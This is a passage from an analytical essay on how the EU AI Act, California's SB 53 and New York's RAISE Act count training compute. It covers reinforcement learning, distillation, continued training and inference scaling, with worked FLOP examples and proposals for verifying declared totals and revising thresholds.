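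One reason to leave out the teacher's training is that a single teacher can help train dozens of models, and adding its full compute to each would give even a tiny model an enormous total. But much of what a student model can do may come from its teacher, so the reported total can greatly understate the computation behind its abilities. The teacher itself would still exceed the threshold, but the Act's duties would not apply to it if its developer used it only internally and never placed it on the EU market.

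None of these choices changes the example model's status in the EU, because pretraining alone took it past 10^25 FLOP, but they can determine whether a smaller model crosses the threshold. Pretraining a model with 100 billion active parameters on 13 trillion tokens takes 7.8×10^24 FLOP. Training it on 2 trillion tokens of attempts brings the total to 9.0×10^24, and counting the compute used to generate those attempts brings it to 9.4×10^24. If the developer had to generate ten times as many attempts to get those 2 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.3×10^25, and generating the unused attempts would have put the model over the threshold.

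It is less clear whether the compute used to score the attempts counts. The Commission excludes the training of a reward model but does not mention running it. If a reward model as large as the example model read all 20 trillion tokens, it would use another 8×10^24 FLOP. The general rule suggests that the developer should include this compute, since the scores determine what the model learns. The question hardly arises for programming tasks that a developer can check with ordinary software tests.

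### Smaller models and companies that modify them

The Commission also uses training compute to decide which models are general-purpose. Its indicative criterion is that a model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. Providers of such models have lighter duties, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. Developers use roughly 10^23 FLOP to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The eight models in the Commission's sample took between 7.5×10^22 and 6.5×10^23 FLOP.

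Training compute alone does not determine whether a model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech meets the criterion but is not general-purpose if it can do nothing else. A chess model trained with the same compute does not meet the criterion. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP still falls under the Act if it is exceptionally versatile.

For models without systemic risk, the European Commission uses a narrower count. It includes only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, which excludes compute used to generate synthetic data. A provider may therefore have two correct totals for one model, depending on which threshold it is checking.

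A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the company does not know the original's training compute and cannot estimate it, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3×10^24 FLOP for an original with systemic risk and 3.3×10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

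Suppose another company obtained the example model straight after pretraining and did the reinforcement learning itself. It would become a provider if it used more than one third of the original compute, which is 6×10^24 FLOP. If it kept every attempt, it would use 3.2×10^24 FLOP, which is also just under the fallback limit, and remain a modifier. If it kept one in ten, it would use 1.04×10^25 FLOP and become a provider. The Commission would then presume that the modified model also poses systemic risk, and the company would have to notify the Commission.

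The European Commission made the limit proportional because training on a given amount of additional data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and even then they have to document only their own changes and data. That expectation dates from when most companies adapted models with light fine-tuning. In its guidelines, the Commission acknowledges that more modifiers may cross the limit as they use more compute.

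### California's definition

SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, so a developer cannot avoid the count by training in integer arithmetic. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model.

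The law can apply to a company from the first day of a training run. A company is a "frontier developer" once it has started training a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough compute to cross the threshold.

California's statute has no equivalent of the Commission's annex and no rule on synthetic data, discarded attempts, reward models or teacher models. The compute used to generate attempts presumably counts, because reinforcement learning cannot happen without them, but a developer could argue that only the parameter updates train the model. The example model would need another 8.2×10^25 operations after pretraining to reach the Californian threshold. If only the updates count, the developer could train it on about 68 trillion tokens of attempts before reaching the threshold. That falls to about 51 trillion if generation also counts, and to about 16 trillion if nine in ten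 attempts are discarded but still count.

The table compares how the EU and California treat each kind of compute.

| Kind of compute | EU systemic-risk threshold, 10^25 | California's SB 53, 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Included | Included |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning updates | Included | Included |
| Generating attempts for reinforcement learning | Included, with discarded attempts | Probably included; discarded attempts unclear |
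| Generating private synthetic data | Included, with discarded data | No rule |
| Training a teacher or reward model | Excluded | No rule |
| Failed experiments and safety tests | Excluded | No rule |
| Training behind weights that a developer reuses | Included | Included when the developer modifies an earlier foundation model |

In California, gaps in the counting rules matter most for models close to the 10^26 threshold. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A company with one model above the threshold is still a frontier developer, but it does not have to publish a report for its models below the threshold, however capable they are.

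### New York and Illinois

According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), New York and Illinois had also enacted frontier AI laws by October 2026, which, like California's, rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Laws with this structure can still count compute differently, as the history of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act shows.

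The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a cost test. A second clause covered models made by distilling a frontier model, if the new model's compute cost more than $5 million. This clause made the student subject to the law because its teacher was, without adding the teacher's compute to the student's total. A student of the teacher in the example could therefore count as a frontier model with a total far below 10^26. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to SB 53, which has no distillation clause.

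### Checking a declared total

A provider that notifies the European Commission has to state its compute to two significant figures and describe how it made the estimate. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold has to keep monitoring the total throughout the model's development. California's transparency report has to give the model's release date, languages, intended uses and similar details, but not its training compute. A developer that decides its model falls below 10^26 does not have to show anyone the calculation.

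Erben and colleagues divide verification into checking the totals providers declare and finding large runs they have not declared. For declared totals, they recommend that providers report both a hardware-based and a parameter-based estimate, along with training time, the number and type of chips, expected utilisation and the model's basic design. A large gap between the two estimates would be a reason to investigate. Cloud companies' billing records would provide another check, although regulators might need new legal powers to obtain them.

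This check works well for a single long pretraining run. If the example model's developer declared 6×10^24 FLOP, records of 10,000 H100 chips running for 53 days would show three times as much. A small understatement would be much harder to detect, because honest estimates by the two methods differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average.

Reinforcement learning makes the check less reliable. When a model generates text token by token, the chips spend much of their time fetching data from memory, so they perform far fewer operations than they could. Suppose the 10,000 chips achieve 40% of their peak speed in training but only 10% in generation. In the simple case where the developer keeps every attempt, generation takes about nine days and training on the attempts about seven. An inspector who assumed 40% throughout would infer 5.6×10^24 FLOP from those sixteen days, but the true figure is 3.2×10^24.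 The inspector therefore needs separate records for each kind of work, as well as the number of tokens the model generated and discarded.

To detect undeclared training runs, Erben and colleagues suggest that cloud companies identify customers who buy large amounts of compute, as banks do under anti-money-laundering rules. Regulators could also keep a register of large computing clusters and protect employees who report violations. A large cluster would show only that a company could have trained a model above the threshold, because the company may be using the chips to serve customers instead.

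They also propose looking for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. This test becomes weaker as methods improve, because an efficient developer will look suspicious and a developer that hides part of its compute can attribute the result to better algorithms. Since outsiders tend to overestimate the compute behind Claude, a regulator relying on their estimates could accuse Anthropic of under-reporting when it had become more efficient.

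Erben and colleagues doubt that regulators can verify compute totals comprehensively without new laws or international agreements. The EU's 2026 amendments let the Commission's AI Office enter premises and examine records to supervise certain AI systems, such as a chatbot sold by the company that trained the underlying model, but not to audit the model's compute total.

### Shared base models and continued pretraining

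A complete record of operations would still not show which model each one belongs to, because companies often pretrain one base model and develop several products from it. The European Commission treats everything a provider does after the large pretraining run as part of the same model's life, so continued pretraining adds to the existing total even under a new product name. Another 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining would take the smaller model from 9.4×10^24 FLOP to 1.03×10^25, above the EU threshold.

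Compute is harder to count when one base model branches into several products. Suppose a company pretrains a base model with 8×10^24 FLOP and turns it into three products, each with a further 10^24. Counted separately, each product has used 9×10^24 and falls below the EU threshold. If all three are stages of one model, as the Commission's broad definition could imply, the total is 1.1×10^25 and the model exceeds the threshold. Under the general rule, the totals should probably be separate, because training one product does not improve the others. If the company later merges the three products into one, the compute for all of them counts, but the guidelines do not state whether to count the base run once or three times. Counting it once seems more sensible, since the company performed those operations only once.

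The one-third rule leaves a gap when a different company continues a model's training. If a developer publishes the weights of a model trained with 8×10^24 FLOP and a second company trains it further with 2.5×10^24, the total is 1.05×10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. But the second company added only 31% as much compute as the original training used, so by the Commission's criterion it is not the provider of the new model, and the original developer never crossed the threshold. The Commission could still intervene, because the criterion is only indicative and the underlying question is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or risk.

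SB 53 leaves a similar case open. If a company adds 2×10^25 operations to an open model that someone else trained with 9×10^25, the result is a frontier model under the statute, because the original run counts. It is less clear whether anyone is its frontier developer. The definition in AGORA's copy refers to a person who "has used, or intends to use" the required computing power, and the second company has used only a fifth of that amount. One could argue that the required total includes the original run, so whoever brings the model to that total is responsible. The statute also leaves "material" undefined, so a developer that updates a model every few weeks must judge whether each small update adds to the count.

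## How post-training raises capability without adding much counted compute

In January 2025, Caputo warned that the EU threshold might miss the real source of reasoning models' abilities unless regulators interpreted the word "cumulative" quite broadly. The Commission has since interpreted it broadly enough to include most reinforcement learning. But the total counts every operation equally, even though an operation spent teaching a pretrained model to reason can add far more capability than one more operation of pretraining.

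### Epoch AI's three problems

In a 2025 essay written with contributors to Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI described three problems with compute-based policies.

Some kinds of training raise capability much more per unit of compute than others. OpenAI probably built o1, its first reasoning model, on GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and o1 scored 77%. On hard problems from school math competitions, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI guesses that the extra training took less than 10% as much compute as pretraining GPT-4o, and that the same compute spent on more pretraining would have changed almost nothing. This is consistent with Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, which has an exponent of 0.054, so 10% more pretraining compute lowers the loss by about 0.5%.

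Another problem is that developers use compute outside the main training run, on teacher models, synthetic data and reward models. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's small phi-4 model took about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget, which Epoch AI considers an extreme case. Some of this work is hard to classify. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot used models to build practice environments for its Kimi K2, with tools, tasks and marking schemes.

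A finished model can also do more when it has good tools. OpenAI's o3 scores much higher with tools than without them, with the same training compute. Anthropic's Claude Code makes Claude far better at programming by connecting it to other software.

Counting more stages would help only with the compute used outside the main run. The EU already counts compute used to generate private synthetic data, and lawmakers could add compute used for reward models. Tools add no training compute, so no training total can reflect them. Counting more stages also wouldn't correct for some stages adding more capability per unit of compute than others. A regulator could in principle give each stage its own weight, but Epoch AI thinks researchers understand too little about what each stage contributes or how the stages interact. If better pretraining algorithms were the only change, lawmakers could simply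 update the threshold from time to time, but finding the right threshold is much harder when the mix of methods keeps changing.

### What reasoning training is worth in pretraining compute

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* expresses the gain from reasoning as an equivalent amount of pretraining. The researchers took a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fitted an S-shaped curve that relates pretraining compute to benchmark scores. From the curve they read off how much pretraining the base model would have needed to match the reasoning model:

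Compute-equivalent gain = pretraining compute needed to match the reasoning model ÷ pretraining compute of the base model

The gain was about 9 for o1 on GPQA Diamond. Estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. These estimates assume that Anthropic made the model by adding reasoning training to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which fits the nearly identical pretraining losses Anthropic published later. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models most likely took less than 20% more training compute than their base models.

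The example model's reinforcement learning, if the developer keeps every attempt, adds 3.2×10^24 FLOP to a pretraining run of 1.8×10^25, or 18%. With a tenfold gain, the finished model would score like one pretrained with 1.8×10^26 FLOP, well above the Californian threshold, while its counted total would be only about a fifth of that threshold. Each operation of reinforcement learning would then be worth about 50 operations of pretraining:

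(1.8×10^26 − 1.8×10^25) ÷ (3.2×10^24) ≈ 50

That overstates the effect of training, because reasoning models also write much longer answers. Epoch AI compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and attributes roughly half of the gain to training and half to the longer thinking. These gains multiply, so splitting a tenfold gain evenly leaves a factor of about 3.2 for training. Each operation of reinforcement learning would then be worth about 12 operations of pretraining.

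I would not rely heavily on either figure, because Epoch AI had few data points, had to guess which model was built on which, and did not separate out improvements in pretraining methods. The gain also varies widely by task. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning barely helped with writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken. It helped most in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and reward the model accordingly. Hacking is probably similar, since an attack on a test system either works or fails.

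### Whose compute the law attributes to the result

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines several techniques that let a new model benefit from earlier training. It predates the Commission's guidelines and SB 53, which have since settled some of the questions it raised.

**Fine-tuning** usually takes very little compute and mostly brings out abilities that the model already has. Pistillo and Villalobos wanted American rules to ignore such light adaptation and count fine-tuning only above 15% of the original training compute. They reasoned that a 2% fall in loss is the smallest that researchers can confidently distinguish from noise, and that under a scaling law with an exponent of 0.15 it takes 14.4% more compute:

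0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.054, the same fall in loss would take about 45% more compute, so the cutoff depends heavily on the choice of scaling law. The cutoff also assumes that a given amount of compute improves a model about as much in fine-tuning as in pretraining. If o1's reasoning training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's compute, it would not have counted under a 15% rule. The EU and California avoid this problem by counting all the fine-tuning that a developer does on its own model. But a different company could do effective reasoning training on that model and stay well below the one-third threshold at which the Commission would treat it as the provider.

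**Distillation** trains a student model to imitate a teacher, using either the teacher's text or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. Estimates of how much compute this saves vary widely. In one set of experiments, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5. DistilBERT, an early language model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate a saving of up to about tenfold. Under EU rules, compute from the teacher's own training does not count towards the student's total.

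One proposal is to cover every student model whose teacher model exceeds the threshold. Another is to lower the threshold tenfold for models that learn from others. Covering every student avoids having to estimate how much compute it saved by learning from a teacher, but it would include very weak models unless the law also set a minimum, as New York's 2025 bill did with its cost test. A tenfold reduction would be too large for some students and too small for others. Both proposals require the regulator to know about the teacher, which may be a model that its developer never released.

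**Reusing an earlier model** can also mean continuing from its weights. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and for 18 months got its gains from post-training alone. The EU counts all of the base run's compute towards each successor, so reuse does not reduce the total. But if post-training adds little compute, several generations can have nearly the same total even though their abilities differ greatly.

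Related methods let a new model learn from an old one and then surpass it. In experiments with reinforcement-learning agents, reusing earlier agents cut the compute needed to match their performance by a factor of 10 to 15, and the compute needed to surpass it by a factor of 2 to 5. It is unclear how well those figures apply to large language models.

**Model expansion** copies the parameters of a small trained model into a larger network, which then learns faster than it would from scratch. Published compute savings range from 20% to 76%. The Commission's rule on reused weights counts the smaller model's training compute toward the larger model's total but does not adjust for the saving. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest lowering the EU threshold for expanded models to 5×10^24 or even 2×10^24 FLOP. A separate threshold seems hard to justify, because a two- to fourfold saving is comparable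 to Nesov's estimate of the gain from new methods in 2026 alone.

### How large reinforcement learning has become

Epoch AI estimates that pretraining took 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. Few developers have published enough to show how much that share has changed. The table compares the compute used in later training with the compute used to train the base model for five reasoning or programming models.

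| Model | What the figure covers | Size relative to the base model's training |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | Reinforcement learning | Under 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Reinforcement learning | Under 1% |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | Preference tuning and reinforcement learning, in chip-hours | 8.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning | About 20% |
| Composer 2.5 | Continued pretraining and reinforcement learning | About 570% |

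Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* provides the figures for Phi-4-reasoning, Llama-Nemotron and R1. Llama-Nemotron's benchmark scores are comparable to R1's, although its reinforcement learning was far smaller relative to its base model. Distillation is part of the explanation, because Nvidia first trained Llama-Nemotron on reasoning written by R1. Microsoft similarly trained Phi-4-reasoning on text from OpenAI's o3-mini.

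Olmo 3 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured about 97,000 chip-hours of final post-training for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, against 1.12 million for its base. Counted in operations, the share is much smaller. The reinforcement-learning trainer processed 18.7 billion tokens, so generating and training on them would have taken roughly:

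(2 + 6) × (3.2×10^10) × (1.87×10^10) ≈ 4.8×10^21 FLOP

If the chips ran at 40% of their peak while training the base model, that run took about 1.6×10^24 FLOP. Reinforcement learning then added about 0.3% to the count, or about 1% if the model generated ten times as many tokens as it trained on. The chips used for parameter updates sat idle about three quarters of the time while the model finished attempts that averaged more than 10,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning can therefore occupy a large share of a company's chips and still add little to the total counted under a law.

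Much of the compute used for post-training is never counted. Across the Olmo 3 project, experiments and other development work used more than 90% of the chip-hours for reinforcement learning, with final runs using the rest. The EU excludes failed experiments from its compute total.

Composer 2.5 is the clearest case of a model whose later training used more compute than its original run. Cursor, which makes programming software, built it on Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5 model. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, 85% of the compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning, which is 5.7 times as much as the base model used. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters. If Moonshot had trained it on 10 trillion tokens, the base model would have used 1.9×10^24 FLOP and Composer 2.5 a total of 1.3×10^25, provided that Cursor's percentage refers to operations. The additional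 training would then have turned a base model far below the EU threshold into one above it, with Cursor as the provider.

For the largest developers, the evidence is mostly indirect. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, released four months earlier. Epoch AI interprets this figure as compute for reasoning training. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still described spending on reinforcement learning as generally small compared with pretraining. Three months later, a newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* estimated that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. If that estimate is right, a threshold set between the two models' totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

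### Whether the gap closes by itself

If compute for reinforcement learning keeps growing, cumulative totals should eventually rise with it, and fixed thresholds would again cover the most capable models. In a 2025 scenario from Epoch AI, reasoning training continues to grow tenfold every three to five months and reaches the scale of the largest training runs, perhaps within a year. After that, it can grow only as fast as training compute overall, about fourfold a year.

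On that path, the example model's developer would need three or four months to bring reinforcement learning from 3.2×10^24 FLOP up to the size of the pretraining run. The total would then be 3.6×10^25 FLOP, still far below California's threshold of 10^26. If reinforcement learning then grew fourfold a year, the total would take another 13 months to reach the threshold, so it would stay below it for about a year and a half overall. If reinforcement learning grew only fourfold a year from the start, the total would stay below the threshold for more than two years.

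The developer may also have good reasons to stop reinforcement learning earlier. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds that pretraining should receive the largest share of a fixed budget, and that the best share for reinforcement learning first rises and then falls as the budget grows. If pretraining stays larger, reinforcement learning can at most double the total compute. The total would then reach the threshold only for models whose pretraining used at least half of it.

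*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports more mixed results. For a model of fixed size, the best share of compute for pretraining fell as the budget grew, which supports the idea that the problem corrects itself. But for larger models given 16 attempts at each problem, more reinforcement learning improved results little and sometimes made them slightly worse, so more pretraining could be the better use of compute in that case. Composer 2.5 does not settle the question, because Cursor started from a model that another company had already pretrained.

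Anthropic's disclosure, the best evidence so far, suggests that growth in reinforcement learning will not quickly push training totals over the compute thresholds. Its totals include reinforcement learning, according to backslashN, yet most of the Claude models it released in 2026 remained below 10^26 operations. Anthropic did not publish the split between training stages, so its reinforcement learning compute may have grown a great deal while more efficient pretraining kept the total down.

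The mismatch could also shrink because reinforcement learning yields smaller gains as it is scaled up. Toby Ord reads OpenAI's charts for o1 as showing that a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from about 33% to 66%. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis, and that better algorithms have probably improved the returns since. If Ord is right, the first small runs added unusually large gains for the compute they used, and the compute totals of later models should track capability more closely than o1's did.

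Once one company has paid for a large reinforcement-learning run, others can train smaller models on the resulting model's reasoning, and they need not count the original run in their own compute totals. The threshold could therefore cover the original developer within a year or two but still not cover these smaller models.

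## Inference compute, which training thresholds do not count

Reasoning training teaches a model to work through a problem at length, but whoever runs the finished model decides how long it works. With the same weights, the model often gives a better answer if it generates a hundred times as many tokens. Neither the EU nor California counts the compute used to generate those tokens towards its threshold, because it is used after training ends.

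*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes inference in deployment from inference that a developer uses to produce training data for its next model. Extra inference in deployment makes a model more capable than its training compute total suggests, without changing that total. Inference that produces training data raises the next model's total, at least under the EU's counting rules. The total still becomes a weaker guide to capability, because a small amount of very good data can add a lot of ability.

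### Amplifying a model below the threshold

Research from 2021 and 2023, before reasoning models existed, suggested that ten times the inference on a task often helps as much as three to ten times the pretraining. Ord turns this into a rule of thumb:

log10(equivalent pretraining compute) = log10(pretraining compute) + 0.7 × log10(increase in inference)

For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute, the formula gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. This is equivalent to training with about 6×10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds up to 10^27. The example model, trained with 1.8×10^25 FLOP, would need about twelve times the usual inference compute to match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

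Nobody could afford a 10,000-fold increase in inference compute on every request, but a user can afford it on a few important tasks. The risk therefore depends on how many tasks someone needs to run. If every task needed a hundred times the inference, the same chips could handle only 1% as many tasks, so use of a model amplified this way would spread slowly. A thief who wanted to run stolen weights at scale would face the same cost, but someone who wanted help with a biological weapon might need only a few very good answers.

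Ord cautions that many ways of using more inference reach a plateau, beyond which extra compute adds nothing until researchers find a better method. A model of GPT-4's level might be unable to use most of a 100,000-fold increase. But developers were raising these plateaus quickly, and OpenAI had shown o3 making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

The first essay argued that inference scaling threatened to break the whole approach of training-compute thresholds. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a revised version that the Centre for the Governance of AI published that October, makes the milder claim that inference complicates thresholds but is no reason to abandon them. Models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be among them. That is a good defence of a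 threshold meant to identify the leading models. It is a much weaker defence if lawmakers want to cover every model with a particular dangerous capability, because heavy inference may give that capability to a model well below the threshold.

### How much training inference can replace

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has proposed an international agreement with much lower limits than any existing law. Developers would have to declare training runs above 10^22 FLOP and get approval for them. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. The example model's pretraining compute is 18 times the training limit, and its reinforcement learning compute, 3.2×10^24 FLOP, is 32 times the post-training limit.

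Limits this low would be of little use if developers could compensate for less training compute by using more inference compute. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested this with public benchmark results during a fellowship at MIRI. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* groups models by estimated training compute and compares how many tokens the best models in each group used to reach a given score. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million.

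Ruiloba Portilla puts the gap between the two token counts at 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25. The counts actually differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, so inference is a somewhat better substitute for training than the 1.4 figure implies. Each token also takes less compute on a smaller model. If a model trained with a tenth of the compute has about a third of the parameters, 14 times as many tokens take only about five times as many operations.

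Ruiloba Portilla thinks the results weaken Ord's argument, but the two agree on the exchange rate. A coefficient of 0.7 means that cutting training compute by one order of magnitude requires 1/0.7, or about 1.4, orders of magnitude more inference. Replacing three orders of magnitude of training compute, as in Ord's example, would take about 3,000 times as many tokens at the 14-fold rate and 16,000 times as many at the 25-fold rate, and Ord's figure of 10,000 falls between the two. They disagree about whether inference can replace that much training. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, returns diminish in every period, and models with more training compute score higher at any given number of tokens.

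OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on the same day, which allows a nearly controlled comparison. The larger model took about nine times as much compute to train. It scored higher at every inference budget and gained about five times as much per extra token on SciCode, a scientific programming test, though the smaller model gained more on an easier test of customer-service tasks. If models trained with more compute benefit more from extra inference on hard problems, a limit on training compute also limits what inference can add.

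The data are limited, however, because most of the training totals are third-party estimates and the benchmarks lean towards science and mathematics. Each result comes from a single run of the benchmark, so the analysis leaves out repeated sampling, in which a user runs the model many times and keeps the best answer. The number of tokens that models can use before their scores level off has also grown on most of the benchmarks.

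### What larger budgets bought in 2026

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute ran a more systematic test for *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than evaluators normally allow, and let them submit up to 999 answers to each task. The table gives the average gains over the usual budget. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in tokens, because some budgets grew much more than others.

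| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench, command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
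| HealthBench, medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench looks small only because the budget barely grew. On HealthBench, using more than 600 times as many tokens barely changed the results. The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems. The scoring is also generous, because a task counts as solved if any of the submitted answers is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points when the software gave them feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 8.3 points when it didn't.

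Hacking showed some of the clearest growth. All ten models the institute tested on capture-the-flag challenges, which require breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text, were still improving at 50 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier, while newer ones mostly kept improving. Ord's plateau therefore seems to come at a higher token count with each generation, so an estimate of how much inference can improve a model goes out of date.

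Beyond a certain point, agents gain more slowly. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, let four coding agents work on 14 open-ended problems for up to 100 million tokens each, then rated their best solutions at each stage on the Elo scale used in chess. They compared the agents with a very simple strategy, which is to start afresh each time and keep the best result. Suppose one person makes n independent attempts and another makes m. Every attempt is equally likely to be the best of all, so the first person wins with probability n/(n+m), and the odds are n to m. On the Elo scale, that is a difference of:

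400 × log10(n/m)

Ten times as many attempts therefore always add 400 points, which makes the larger set a ten-to-one favorite over the smaller one. The agents often beat this rate early in a session because they learned from their own mistakes, but at the largest budgets all four were improving more slowly than this. On one packing problem, splitting 100 million tokens among three sessions gave a rating 264 points higher than using them all in one.

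In other studies from the same year, extra tokens improved results only slightly or not at all. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) tested agents on post-training other AI models. When the target was school mathematics, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the remaining 11 million tokens added 2.1 points. On harder targets, agents refined their initial strategy but didn't find a better one. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information, reports no gain for GPT-5.6 Terra from a higher reasoning setting, but that setting used only 12% more tokens, so it barely tested heavy inference. Combining three runs tripled the cost and didn't help either.

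The software around a model can affect its performance more than the amount of inference does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with standard software, depending on its reasoning setting. With software that preserved the model's private reasoning between moves, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. The best of those runs scored 99.9% and cost about $19,000, while the most expensive run with standard software scored 35.2% and cost about $50,000. A regulator who judged capability only by spending would have ranked the weaker run higher. By November, GPT-6.2 had reached 100%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, so the benchmark can no longer measure gains from more inference.

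### Inference that trains the next model

A developer can also make the gains from heavy inference permanent. The developer runs a model for a long time on each problem, trains a new model to produce the same answers quickly, and repeats the process with the new model. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification.

Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero is the standard example. Its neural network could suggest a move without searching, but the program chose better moves when it also searched through thousands of possible continuations. The program played 25,000 games against itself using search, trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen, and then played again with the improved network. After 40 days it had an Elo rating of about 5,185, far above any human player. Even without search, the final network was rated 3,055, which is professional level.

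Ord is unsure whether this would work for language models, and in October 2025 had not seen a company succeed with it. Most questions put to a language model have no outcome as clear as a win at Go. Ruiloba Portilla finds only that conditions for it are becoming more favourable. The cost of running one well-known set of benchmarks has fallen about 73-fold a year by one estimate and 27-fold by another, and developers increasingly choose smaller models that are cheap to run.

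The EU would count little compute for this. Suppose the example model generates 100,000 tokens on each of a million hard problems. That takes 4×10^22 FLOP, or about 0.2% of its pretraining compute, and a successor trained on the best answers might improve far more than it would from 0.2% more pretraining. A developer could also repeat the process many times before releasing anything, so regulators might not learn how capable its internal models had become until it placed one on the EU market.

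The same technique could make thresholds work better. If developers were short of good text and used inference to generate more, they could return to larger pretraining runs, and total training compute would rise along with capability.

### Ord's two-part threshold

Ord suggests a fix that keeps training compute as the main measure. A law would cover any model pretrained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and also any model above a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, if its developer had post-trained it to make use of heavy inference. A regulator would not have to track how anyone used the model, because it could tell from the model's training whether the model could benefit from long reasoning.

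The second part would cover many models today. Reasoning training still set some models apart in 2025, but most large developers now do it routinely, so the rule would work much like a plain threshold of 10^24 FLOP. It would cover Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, whose base took roughly 1.6×10^24 FLOP to train, and gpt-oss-120b, at an estimated 4.9×10^24. It would not cover gpt-oss-20b, at 5.5×10^23, although that model can also reason at length.

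Lawmakers would also have to define which post-training makes a model subject to the lower threshold. Defining it by how much compute it uses would be hard, because Olmo 3's reinforcement learning took only about 5×10^21 FLOP, a twentieth of MIRI's limit for post-training. Defining it by purpose would invite disputes, since a developer might say that it had trained a model to program and that long reasoning was a side effect. Ord concedes that the two-part rule is more complex and less clear-cut than a single number.

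Ord's later version puts more weight on testing what models can do with large inference budgets. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers to consider inference when assessing risks. This helps only with models the law already covers, unless the Commission uses its power to designate others. California has no such power under SB 53.

### Setting a limit on inference itself

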